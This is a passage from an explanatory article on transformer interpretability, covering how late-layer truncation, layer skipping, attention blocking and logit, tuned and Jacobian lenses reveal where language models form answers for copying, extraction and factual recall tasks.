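# Where transformer language models form their answers: what removing late layers does to copying, extraction and factual recall

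## How layers build a prediction, and what it means to remove them

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which adds a correction to the result so far. To find out what the layers contribute, researchers remove some and test what the model can still do. They often remove the last layers, because some abilities survive the loss of many of them while others decline as soon as any are removed. What such an experiment shows about where an answer forms depends on the task and on exactly what the researchers removed.

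### From tokens to scores

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes how the model works in three steps. First, an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest version. A series of layers then modifies that vector. Finally, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

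Each position in the text has its own vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

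A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (also called the MLP or FFN). Attention moves information from earlier positions to the current one, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each of those positions. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through one more matrix into the residual stream. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position without using any other position, so a name early in the prompt can reach the final position only through attention.

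Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out for the kind of transformer now in common use. With h_0 for the embedding and h_l for the residual stream after layer l, their equations come to:

a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l−1)))

m_l = FeedForward_l(Norm(h_(l−1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. (In some models the two parts run side by side on the same input instead of one after the other.) If F_l stands for the whole output of layer l, that is a_l + m_l, then for a model with L layers:

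h_L = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_L

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. The model predicts the next token using only the vector at the last position, and a softmax turns that vector's logits into probabilities.

The sum is exact, but each term F_l depends on everything the layers below it have added, both at its own position and, through attention, at earlier positions. Removing one term therefore changes the terms after it.

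### Copying, extraction and recall

Copying means reproducing exact tokens from the prompt. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" The right output is "Einstein". The prompt contains only one name, so the model has little to search for, and the difficulty is getting the tokens right. They therefore score "albert" separately from "einstein", because "albert" refers to the right man but does not copy the prompt. nostalgebraist uses an even simpler prompt with no question, a sentence about the word "plasma" that begins to repeat itself and stops just before the word would appear again.

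Extraction means finding the part of the prompt that answers a question and returning it. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give the model a text stating that the capital of Somalia is Mogadishu and the capital of Poland is Warsaw, then ask for the capital of Poland. The model has to return Warsaw and not Mogadishu.

In factual recall, the answer is absent from the prompt and has to come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Merullo and colleagues create a recall prompt by deleting the two statements about capitals, which leaves a worked example about Somalia, to show the format, and then the question about Poland. They call the task "extractive" when the prompt includes the statements and "abstractive" when it doesn't.

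These labels describe the prompt, not necessarily how the model answers it. Even when "Warsaw" appears in the text, a model could still retrieve it from its weights, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. This is one reason to remove parts of a model. If it can still answer without the parts it needs for recall, it must be getting the answer another way.

Standard benchmarks usually mix these task types. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, illustrate this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that is often treated as a test of knowledge. One item asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers WPA, Access Point, WAP and Access Port as options A to D. The model has to recall that the answer is an access point and also look up its letter, B, which is linked to that answer only in the prompt. Other benchmarks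 score the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option, so they require much less of this lookup. If removing layers lowers a model's MMLU score, it may have damaged either recall or lookup.

### Four ways to take something out

| Intervention | What changes | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The model loses every layer after layer l, and the final Norm and unembedding take h_l as input | Layers 1 to l, at every position |
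| Skipping | One layer, or a block of layers, inside the stack hands its input on unaltered: h_l = h_(l−1) | The layers below; the layers above keep their weights but receive a different input |
| Ablating one part | A fixed or borrowed value, often zero, replaces a_l or m_l | The other part of the same layer, and the weights of all other layers |
| Blocking attention | In chosen layers, certain positions can no longer draw on certain tokens | All feed-forward parts, and attention to all other tokens |

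How researchers can remove attention depends on the model's architecture. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares two models that mix attention with other mechanisms. In the Qwen model, each layer is of one type, so the experimenters skip whole layers. In the Falcon model, attention and a state-space component (an alternative to attention) run in parallel inside every block, so the experimenters can zero one while the other and the feed-forward part keep running. The paper warns against comparing the size of the damage across the two models because the interventions differ. The same caution applies well beyond these two models, since removing attention can disable quite different parts of a model.

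The value that replaces a component's output also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. If a feed-forward part adds roughly the same vector for every prompt, and later layers depend on that vector, setting the output to zero removes it along with anything specific to the prompt. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. Truncation and skipping are zero ablations of entire layers, so the same concern applies to them. When a model fails after layers are removed, those layers may have computed something the task needed, or the remaining layers may have received an input unlike anything in training.

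Blocking attention is the most selective of the four, but what it tests depends on whether the experimenter removes the weight before or after the softmax. Suppose a head at the last position gives weights of 0.6 to "Einstein", 0.3 to "friend" and 0.1 to everything else. If the experimenter excludes "Einstein" before the softmax, the remaining weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head takes in much more of "friend" than before. He et al. instead set the weight to zero after the softmax. The other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.1, so a failure cannot come from extra attention to the wrong tokens in that step.

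Neither version completely isolates the blocked token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) note that information may already have passed between two positions in an earlier layer, so they block a range of layers rather than a single one. This reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Information about the name can also reach the last position indirectly, through other words in the prompt.

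### Truncation is the same thing as the logit lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a way of looking at a model without changing it. The researcher runs the complete model, takes the residual stream at some middle layer, and applies the final Norm and the unembedding to it as though it were the last. In Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the derivation takes two lines. The model's real output, starting from layer l, is

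logits = W_U · Norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L)

and the lens sets all the later outputs to zero:

lens at l = W_U · Norm(h_l)

Truncating the model after layer l does not change what layers 1 to l compute, because no layer in a transformer receives input from a higher one. They produce the same h_l, and the same Norm and unembedding turn it into scores. Truncation and the lens therefore give identical scores for a single next token. Truncating at a series of layers is the same experiment as taking lens readings at those layers, so truncation has every weakness of the lens, such as its bias towards certain words in the middle layers. This equivalence holds only if the shortened model is not retrained, because further training changes h_l, the unembedding or both.

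A lens on the intact model cannot reproduce the results of skipping, partial ablation or attention blocking. In all three, the layers above the damage keep running on an altered input and produce vectors that occur nowhere in the intact run. The only exceptions are trivial cases at the very top, such as skipping the last layer, which is the same as truncating just before it.

Truncation and the lens give the same predictions at every position of a fixed text, but they can diverge when the model generates a longer answer. If a shortened model writes "Poland" where the full model writes "Warsaw", the shortened model then continues a text containing "Poland", while a lens on the full model gives readings for a text containing "Warsaw".

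Early exit speeds up generation by letting the model stop at a different layer for each token. According to *River-LLM* (2026), a token that stopped at layer 10 has no keys or values in layer 11 and above, so a later token that goes deeper cannot attend to it in those layers. Engineers either copy the token's last vector upwards and compute keys and values from it, or mask the token in the upper layers. Copying can introduce errors that spread as generation continues, according to *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding (D³)* (2025).

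There is some evidence that the gap matters less in late layers. Csordás et al. skipped single layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for only the early part of a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack barely changed the computations at those positions, except for some layers at the very top. Still, results on generated text are not equivalent to lens readings. For example, He et al. count a name as copied if it appears anywhere in a completion of up to twelve tokens.

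### A model with four layers and three words

An invented model with four layers and a vocabulary of three words (Warsaw, Poland and "the") illustrates these distinctions. Each triple below gives the words' scores in that order. The embedding contributes nothing and the example omits Norm, so the layers' scores add up. One prompt asks for the capital of Poland, which requires recall, and the other states the answer first, which requires extraction.

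| Layer | Recall: layer adds | Recall: total | Extraction: layer adds | Extraction: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −1, 0) | (5, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |

The full model answers "Warsaw" to both prompts. Removing the layers after layer 2, which are half the stack, leaves the model able to extract the answer but not recall it. It still answers "Warsaw" to the extraction prompt, by 3 to 1, but it answers "Poland" to the recall prompt, by 3 to 0.

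Real models can show the same pattern. Merullo and colleagues decoded every layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, on their two prompts about Poland. On the recall prompt, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. On the extraction prompt, "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 16 on. Because decoding a layer gives the same output as removing all the layers after it, cutting the model after layer 17 would make it answer "Poland" to the recall prompt and "Warsaw" to the extraction prompt. These results come from a single pair of prompts, so they don't show how general the pattern is.

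If we instead skip only layer 3, and layer 4 adds what it added before, the recall total is (0, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (1, −1, 0) = (1, 2, 0). The answer is "Poland" again, but by a narrower margin than under truncation. The extraction total is (4, 0, 0), so the answer is still "Warsaw".

The condition in that calculation would not hold in a real network, because removing layer 3 changes what layer 4 receives. In the intact run, layer 4 received a total of (4, 3, 0) and added (1, −1, 0). Without layer 3, it receives (0, 3, 0) and adds something else. It might add (3, −2, 0), which brings the total to (3, 1, 0) and restores "Warsaw". Researchers call this compensation, or self-repair. It might just as easily add (0, 1, 0), which brings the total to (0, 4, 0) and puts "Warsaw" further behind. We can't calculate which would happen from the intact run alone.

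Csordás and colleagues measured this knock-on effect by running a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B normally, then again with one layer skipped. They computed how much each later layer's output changed, relative to the size of that output, and took the maximum over positions and over ten grade-school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later outputs a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the late layers mattered just as much for the prediction. So the simple sum, with every other term held fixed, seems to be a tolerable approximation for that model's late layers and a poor one for its early ones.

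### What "the answer forms here" can mean

People who say that an answer forms at a certain layer may have any of three things in mind.

When researchers say that a model forms its answer at layer l, they may mean that the answer is readable there, in that a lens ranks it at or near the top. They may mean that the prediction has settled, so that no later layer changes it. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls this "saturation" and defines it formally as the top-ranked token staying the same in every layer after l. Or they may mean that layer l produces the answer, in the causal sense that interfering with the layer changes the model's output.

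On the recall prompt in the example, all three point to layer 3. "Warsaw" first ranks top there and stays top through the later layers, and without layer 3 the model outputs "Poland", assuming layer 4 does not adapt. On the extraction prompt, the three differ. "Warsaw" is readable and has settled at layer 2, but skipping that layer leaves a total of (2, 0, 0), which still gives "Warsaw". No single layer is necessary for that answer because several layers contribute to it.

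Truncation bears directly on the first two meanings. If a prediction has settled by layer l, cutting the model there or anywhere above cannot change the next token, because a truncated model's output is identical to the lens's output at the same layer. We can conclude much less when the answer disappears after a cut, because the lower layers may already hold the information in a form that only the later layers turn into a high score for the right word.

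An answer that can be read from a layer may be far from settled. On the recall prompt in GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" is the top word for four layers and then loses its place. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning that a model writes out, using position in the text instead of depth in the stack. Decoding the eventual answer early does not show that the model's own output favours it at that point, or that the preference would survive the rest of the computation.

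Even very small models can contain readable information that they barely use to produce their answers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks that process nested brackets, a task whose correct procedure is fully known. The depth of nesting, a distance, and the most recent open bracket can all be decoded from these networks. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance hardly affects performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroys it.

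Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found something similar in a full language model, Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a variant of the logit lens that accounts for the average effect of the later layers. It shows "Texas" at "Dallas" from an early layer, and at the last word of the prompt from layer 23 of 34. They then swapped the state for another, one position at a time. Swapping it at the city's position made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Swapping it at the last position did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt the model answered "California", the name of the substitute state.

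Although the swap failed, the last position does affect the answer. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced its entire vector with the one from a run about Oakland, the answer changed from layer 25 on. By then the vector contains the information that determines the output, but the model does not use the readable "Texas" in it to find the capital.

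## Reading a prediction before the last layer

A single run with the logit lens shows how cutting the model at any layer would change its next-token prediction, but the scores from earlier layers are hard to interpret. In training, the unembedding only receives vectors from the last layer, so it may not give sensible scores for vectors from earlier ones. Two newer lenses correct for this in different ways, and some findings about early layers appear with one lens but not another.

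### The logit lens on GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, with part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. The top tokens in the middle layers were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million". The abstract continues with "billion", and the full model predicted a comma. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top, even where it was not yet first.

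The lens almost never showed the token the model had just read. After a single layer, the decoded scores already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, from resembling the input in the lower layers to resembling the output in the upper ones.

That is puzzling for copying, since a model that has to repeat a rare word must keep it somewhere. In the repetitive sentence about "plasma", the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. But where "plasma" first occurred, the word itself kept a strikingly high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, but noted that the tokens of "GPT", which were just as new in the other text, were not preserved as well.

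The lens works only if the intermediate vectors have the same format as the last one. A network could compute the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors before each layer, and the unembedding would then turn every vector except the last into nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so keeping the same format is easy. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and other models follow them less closely.

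### When the format does not match

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens did badly on several models that came out after GPT-2, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw.

They also measured the lens's bias towards particular words by averaging its probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the average of the model's final probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, it was only 0.0068 bits.

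The bias has two sources. The lens, like any zero ablation, leaves out whatever the later layers add equally to every prompt. The format of the representations also changes across layers, so a direction that means one thing in layer 10 may mean something else in layer 30.

An example with a two-number vector shows both problems. Suppose there is no Norm, and the unembedding uses the first number as the score for "Warsaw" and the second as the score for "Poland". At layer 2 the vector is (1, 3). The remaining layers always swap the two numbers and then add 2 to the first, so the final vector is (5, 1) and the model answers "Warsaw". The logit lens at layer 2 gives "Poland" the higher score, 3 to 1, even though the vector at that layer already determines the right answer.

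### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a correction for each layer and apply it to h_l before the final Norm and the unembedding:

tuned lens at l = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l converts the layer's format into the last layer's format, and the vector b_l adds what the later layers add on average. In the example, A_l would swap the two numbers and b_l would be (2, 0), so the lens would show (5, 1), as the full model does.

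To find A_l and b_l, Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained the correction for 250 steps to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The training doesn't use the true next word, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. On a passage where the logit lens showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, the tuned lens gave plausible words. They also removed the directions that most affected the lens's output, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

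Still, this lens and truncation measure different things. Reading a layer with the lens amounts to replacing all the later layers with one small trained layer. That trained layer can use any pattern in the vector that tends to accompany the model's final output, even if the later layers don't use that pattern.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July, replace the training with a measurement. They calculate how a small change to the vector at layer l would change the last layer's vector, both at the same position and at every later one. For a single prompt this gives a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

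J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at l = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

If J_l is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-number example, J_l swaps the numbers, and this lens shows (3, 1). That gives the right answer but leaves out the constant 2, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

The average includes later positions, so the vector makes a high-ranking word more likely to appear at some point in the model's output, not necessarily next. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in lower layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

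They report that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the output straight away. That makes it a poor tool for finding intermediate results, but it may still be good for finding the layer from which the output is predictable.

In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise. Either the lens fails there, or those layers don't yet hold anything that a word could express. To test this without a lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names and measured how closely the resulting vector resembled each country's. In early layers, the resemblance followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, the vector stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The model therefore does change at about the depth where the lens readings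 begin to make sense, but earlier layers may still hold content that the lens misses.

### Frequent words in early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of which words appear at which depth. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. First they cut Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded the top token at every layer, and sorted the tokens by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

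At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, but these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. When the top prediction at layer 1 was a token outside the most common hundred, later layers replaced it nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". With little context available, a common word is the best guess, and later layers improve on it.

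The logit lens, however, shows the reverse, with tokens from outside the most common thousand dominating the early layers. So a model cut after its first layer, with no retraining, would mostly produce rare tokens and not "the". The frequent words might come from the tuned lens itself. If an early vector contains little information, a lens trained to imitate the final output does best by predicting from word frequencies, and b_l alone could supply those.

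Gupta and colleagues tested for this by comparing the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token in early layers with the average at the last layer. The two matched, but this is weak evidence because the training rewards that match. They also argue that a fault in the training would show up at every layer, since every layer's correction is trained on the same objective. But later vectors contain more information, so a lens would rely less on token frequencies there.

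In their third and better test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it had about the same weight as a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, and tokens that are actually that rare appeared far less often. The lens's training therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for this word. The safest reading is that the earliest vectors contain little information about the next token beyond how common the candidates are.

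### Function words, content words and facts

Gupta and colleagues then grouped predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each category. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. A word can be read out once it reaches the top rank, but it may still lose that rank in a later layer. The same order appeared when they recorded the last time a word moved into the top rank instead of the first time.

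If the lens shows "the" in early layers almost regardless of the text, those layers will match the final prediction whenever it happens to be "the". In such cases, the later layers may still check the word against the context and leave it unchanged. An early match therefore doesn't establish that the model finishes easy words early and uses its remaining layers for hard ones.

The factual prompts, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", came from MQuAKE, a set of 9,218 facts, and the analysis included only those the model answered correctly. Single-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first one took until about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens, such as "City" after "New York", needed fewer layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens became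 the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes longer because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow it. Another possible explanation is that facts with longer answers are more obscure, because tokenisers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones. The averages also come from different sets of questions. For two-token answers in Pythia, 353 prompts met the test for the first token and 2,085 for the second. Among wrong answers, the first token of a longer answer took no more layers than a single-token answer, although later tokens still tended to take fewer layers than the first.

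The layer at which an answer becomes readable depends on the model and the lens, and some work with other lenses finds recalled facts readable only at the very end of the stack. The more reliable result is that later tokens of an answer become readable at earlier layers than the first token. Cutting a model off at an early layer could therefore leave it able to finish a name but unable to start it, so experiments that score only the first token will make recall look more fragile than experiments that supply the first token and score the rest.

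### Do harder questions need more layers?

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty directly instead of comparing nouns with determiners, which differ in many other ways too. They generated short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and had models complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Models had to combine between two and ten relations, with 100 stories at each length, and every answer was one token. They tested models from five model families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens to measure how close each vector already was to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing.

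In every model, family words became readable from around two-thirds of the way up the layers. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both accuracy and the total probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. The total probability doesn't depend on the model getting the answer right, so low scores on long stories alone don't explain the delay.

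They also traced how information moves between positions by changing one relation in a story and then restoring the original vector at one position and layer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally left its own position at an earlier layer. Harder stories therefore seem to need more layers, with mixing between positions starting earlier and the answer becoming readable later. The authors acknowledge that the evidence for pretrained models is limited, and each of these tracing tests used at most 30 stories.

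When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the answers to harder stories clearly became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models. The retrained models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. Models trained with only small adjustments to their attention parts kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their answers became readable at similar depths regardless of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues had earlier found no sign that harder problems use more depth, but they averaged over all the tokens of each answer, which could hide a delay at the one token that matters.

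*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a different result for multiple-choice questions. The study took 100 questions from each of four datasets, ranging from everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) to graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), and reduced each question to four options. It used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer. The "hard decision layer" is the one where the model's final choice rises most in this ranking, on average.

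| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before / after / final, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy before / after / final, SuperGPQA | Average rank of the final choice at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 / 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.24 / 0.40 / 0.41 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 0.24 / 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.41 / 0.32 | 1.42 to 1.97 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 0.30 / 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.36 / 0.41 | 1.56 to 1.90 |
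| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 / 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.33 / 0.37 | 1.32 to 1.50 |

Every model has such a layer, since some jump must be the biggest. How sharp the jump is and whether it stays at the same layer are more informative. In Qwen it is very sharp. From layer 25 on, the final choice almost always ranks first and accuracy barely changes. The term "hard decision" fits Llama less well, because its accuracy on the three easier datasets rises by a further 0.14 to 0.17 after the jump. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that engineers could remove up to 44% of Llama's layers and keep competitive accuracy, but by their own figures the model would lose a good part of its score.

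The position of the jump hardly depends on the dataset, except for Llama on SuperGPQA, where the jump comes five layers later. The delay could be due to difficulty, since SuperGPQA is the hardest dataset, but the jump returned to layer 18 after light fine-tuning. The SuperGPQA results are also noisy, because an accuracy of 0.4 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.05.

An average can also jump at one layer while the results for individual questions keep changing. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, ran 3,000 MMLU questions through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the correct letter's lead over its closest rival at each layer. Of the 9,000 runs, 5,501 ended with the right answer. In 3,790 of those, more than two thirds, the lead was still changing too much in the last layers to pass Rana's test for stability.

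In other experiments, Rana used neither letters nor vocabulary lenses, and had four models answer short questions whose answers were countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer, Rana averaged the last-position vectors of all the training questions that had received it, then checked whether a new question's vector lay closest to the average for its own answer. The score stayed low for the first half to two-thirds of the layers, then rose abruptly at one layer, which Rana calls the onset. These experiments show that the abrupt rise isn't limited to letters or the logit lens, but they can't show whether difficulty delays the onset, because they don't compare easy with hard questions.

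The results from the family stories and the multiple-choice tests may be compatible. The lens tracks the answer itself in the stories, but in multiple choice it tracks a letter, which the model can pick only after comparing the options to some extent. If a model always writes the letter in the same few layers, the lens will show the same depth for easy and hard questions, even if comparing the options took more layers for some questions than for others.

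### How an answer letter rises

Gupta and colleagues found that the letter rises in two phases. Within about the first half of the layers, all the valid options move to the top of the ranking together. In the later layers, the top-ranked option can change repeatedly. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B tended to rank A highest in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" ranked highest on average until the last layer, whatever the final answer was.

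To check this without a lens, they took the last-position vector from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. The tuned lens predicted the layer where the answers switched in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B, it predicted the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked among the top words.

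In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B choose an answer letter. They used MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of choosing a sensible continuation) and a task they wrote that needs no knowledge. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. The model only has to find "yellow" in the list and give its letter, so the task is extraction followed by a lookup.

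Although Olmo scored 100% on the colour task, 62% on HellaSwag and 54% on MMLU, the lens reading for the answer letter rose in the same layers on all three, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29 of 32. The other two models had their largest increases at different layers, but were just as consistent across tasks. This supports the idea that letter-based lens readings show when a model writes the letter rather than when it works out the answer.

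Attention does most of this writing. In Olmo, the feed-forward parts raised the scores of all four letters about equally, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the right one from the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed noticeably. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, both Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the prompt's labels at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23. Removing layer 29 and the layers after it could therefore make Olmo fail such a question even if it had already picked the right option.

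### Present but unreadable, readable but unused

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a clear case of an answer that is present before the logit lens can show it. They ran Olmo on two versions of a question, with the right option under different letters, and moved the last-position vector from one run to the other. Below layer 22 this had no effect. At layer 24 it made the model give the other run's letter, and a single attention head was responsible. The letter's biggest gains on the lens came two and five layers later. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that later layers need a few steps to turn the stored choice into a high score for a token. The choice may be stored as a position in the list, with the letter added only afterwards.

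All three lenses are also limited to describing a vector in single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues took the vector that Claude Sonnet 4.5 forms for a concept and separated out the part that a handful of Jacobian-lens directions can express. This part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance but had most of the influence on what the model said. They asked the model to think of something in a category, then swapped in another item. The new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part the lens can express, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

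That is good evidence that the model uses readable content when it has to name something, but it doesn't show that every task depends on such content. Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping the last-position "Texas" had little effect, which shows that some readable content goes unused. Rana also found a faint trace of the answer well before the onset. Shifting the vector towards the right answer at that point almost never corrected a wrong reply, whereas shifts after the onset did change replies.

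Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. Scores barely changed on MMLU and on SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a passage. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, fell below those of a smaller Claude model, as did scores on questions that need two steps of reasoning. Extraction therefore seems to depend much less than free recall on what a lens can show. But they spared any token among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, which would usually include the answer. The experiment shows that extraction can work without other readable words in those layers, but leaves open whether it can work without a readable answer.

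## Removing late feed-forward parts: recalled answers against answers in the prompt

A more direct way to compare extraction with recall is to disable the same parts of a model on both kinds of prompt and see which loses more accuracy. Merullo and colleagues did this in 2023 with six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). They removed feed-forward parts, starting with the last layer, and left all the attention in place. Recall accuracy fell sharply after far fewer removals than extraction accuracy did. They concluded that feed-forward parts specialise in recalling facts and attention in copying from the prompt.

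### Two tasks, each in two versions

The first task asks for capitals, as in the prompts about Poland, and covers 248 countries and territories. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that stating the capitals in the extraction prompt makes the question much easier, so this comparison changes the difficulty as well as the source of the answer.

The second task has 200 prompts about coloured objects. Each prompt lists a few, such as a brown sheet of paper and a red fidget spinner, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first, and its answer shows whether to capitalise the colour. If the example's answer is "silver", the right response is "brown", which appears in the prompt. If it is "Silver", the right response is "Brown", which doesn't. The two versions are closely matched, differing by a single character. But the model has to find the same colour in both, and the "recall"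 version only adds a capital letter, which requires no knowledge of the world.

### From the country to its capital

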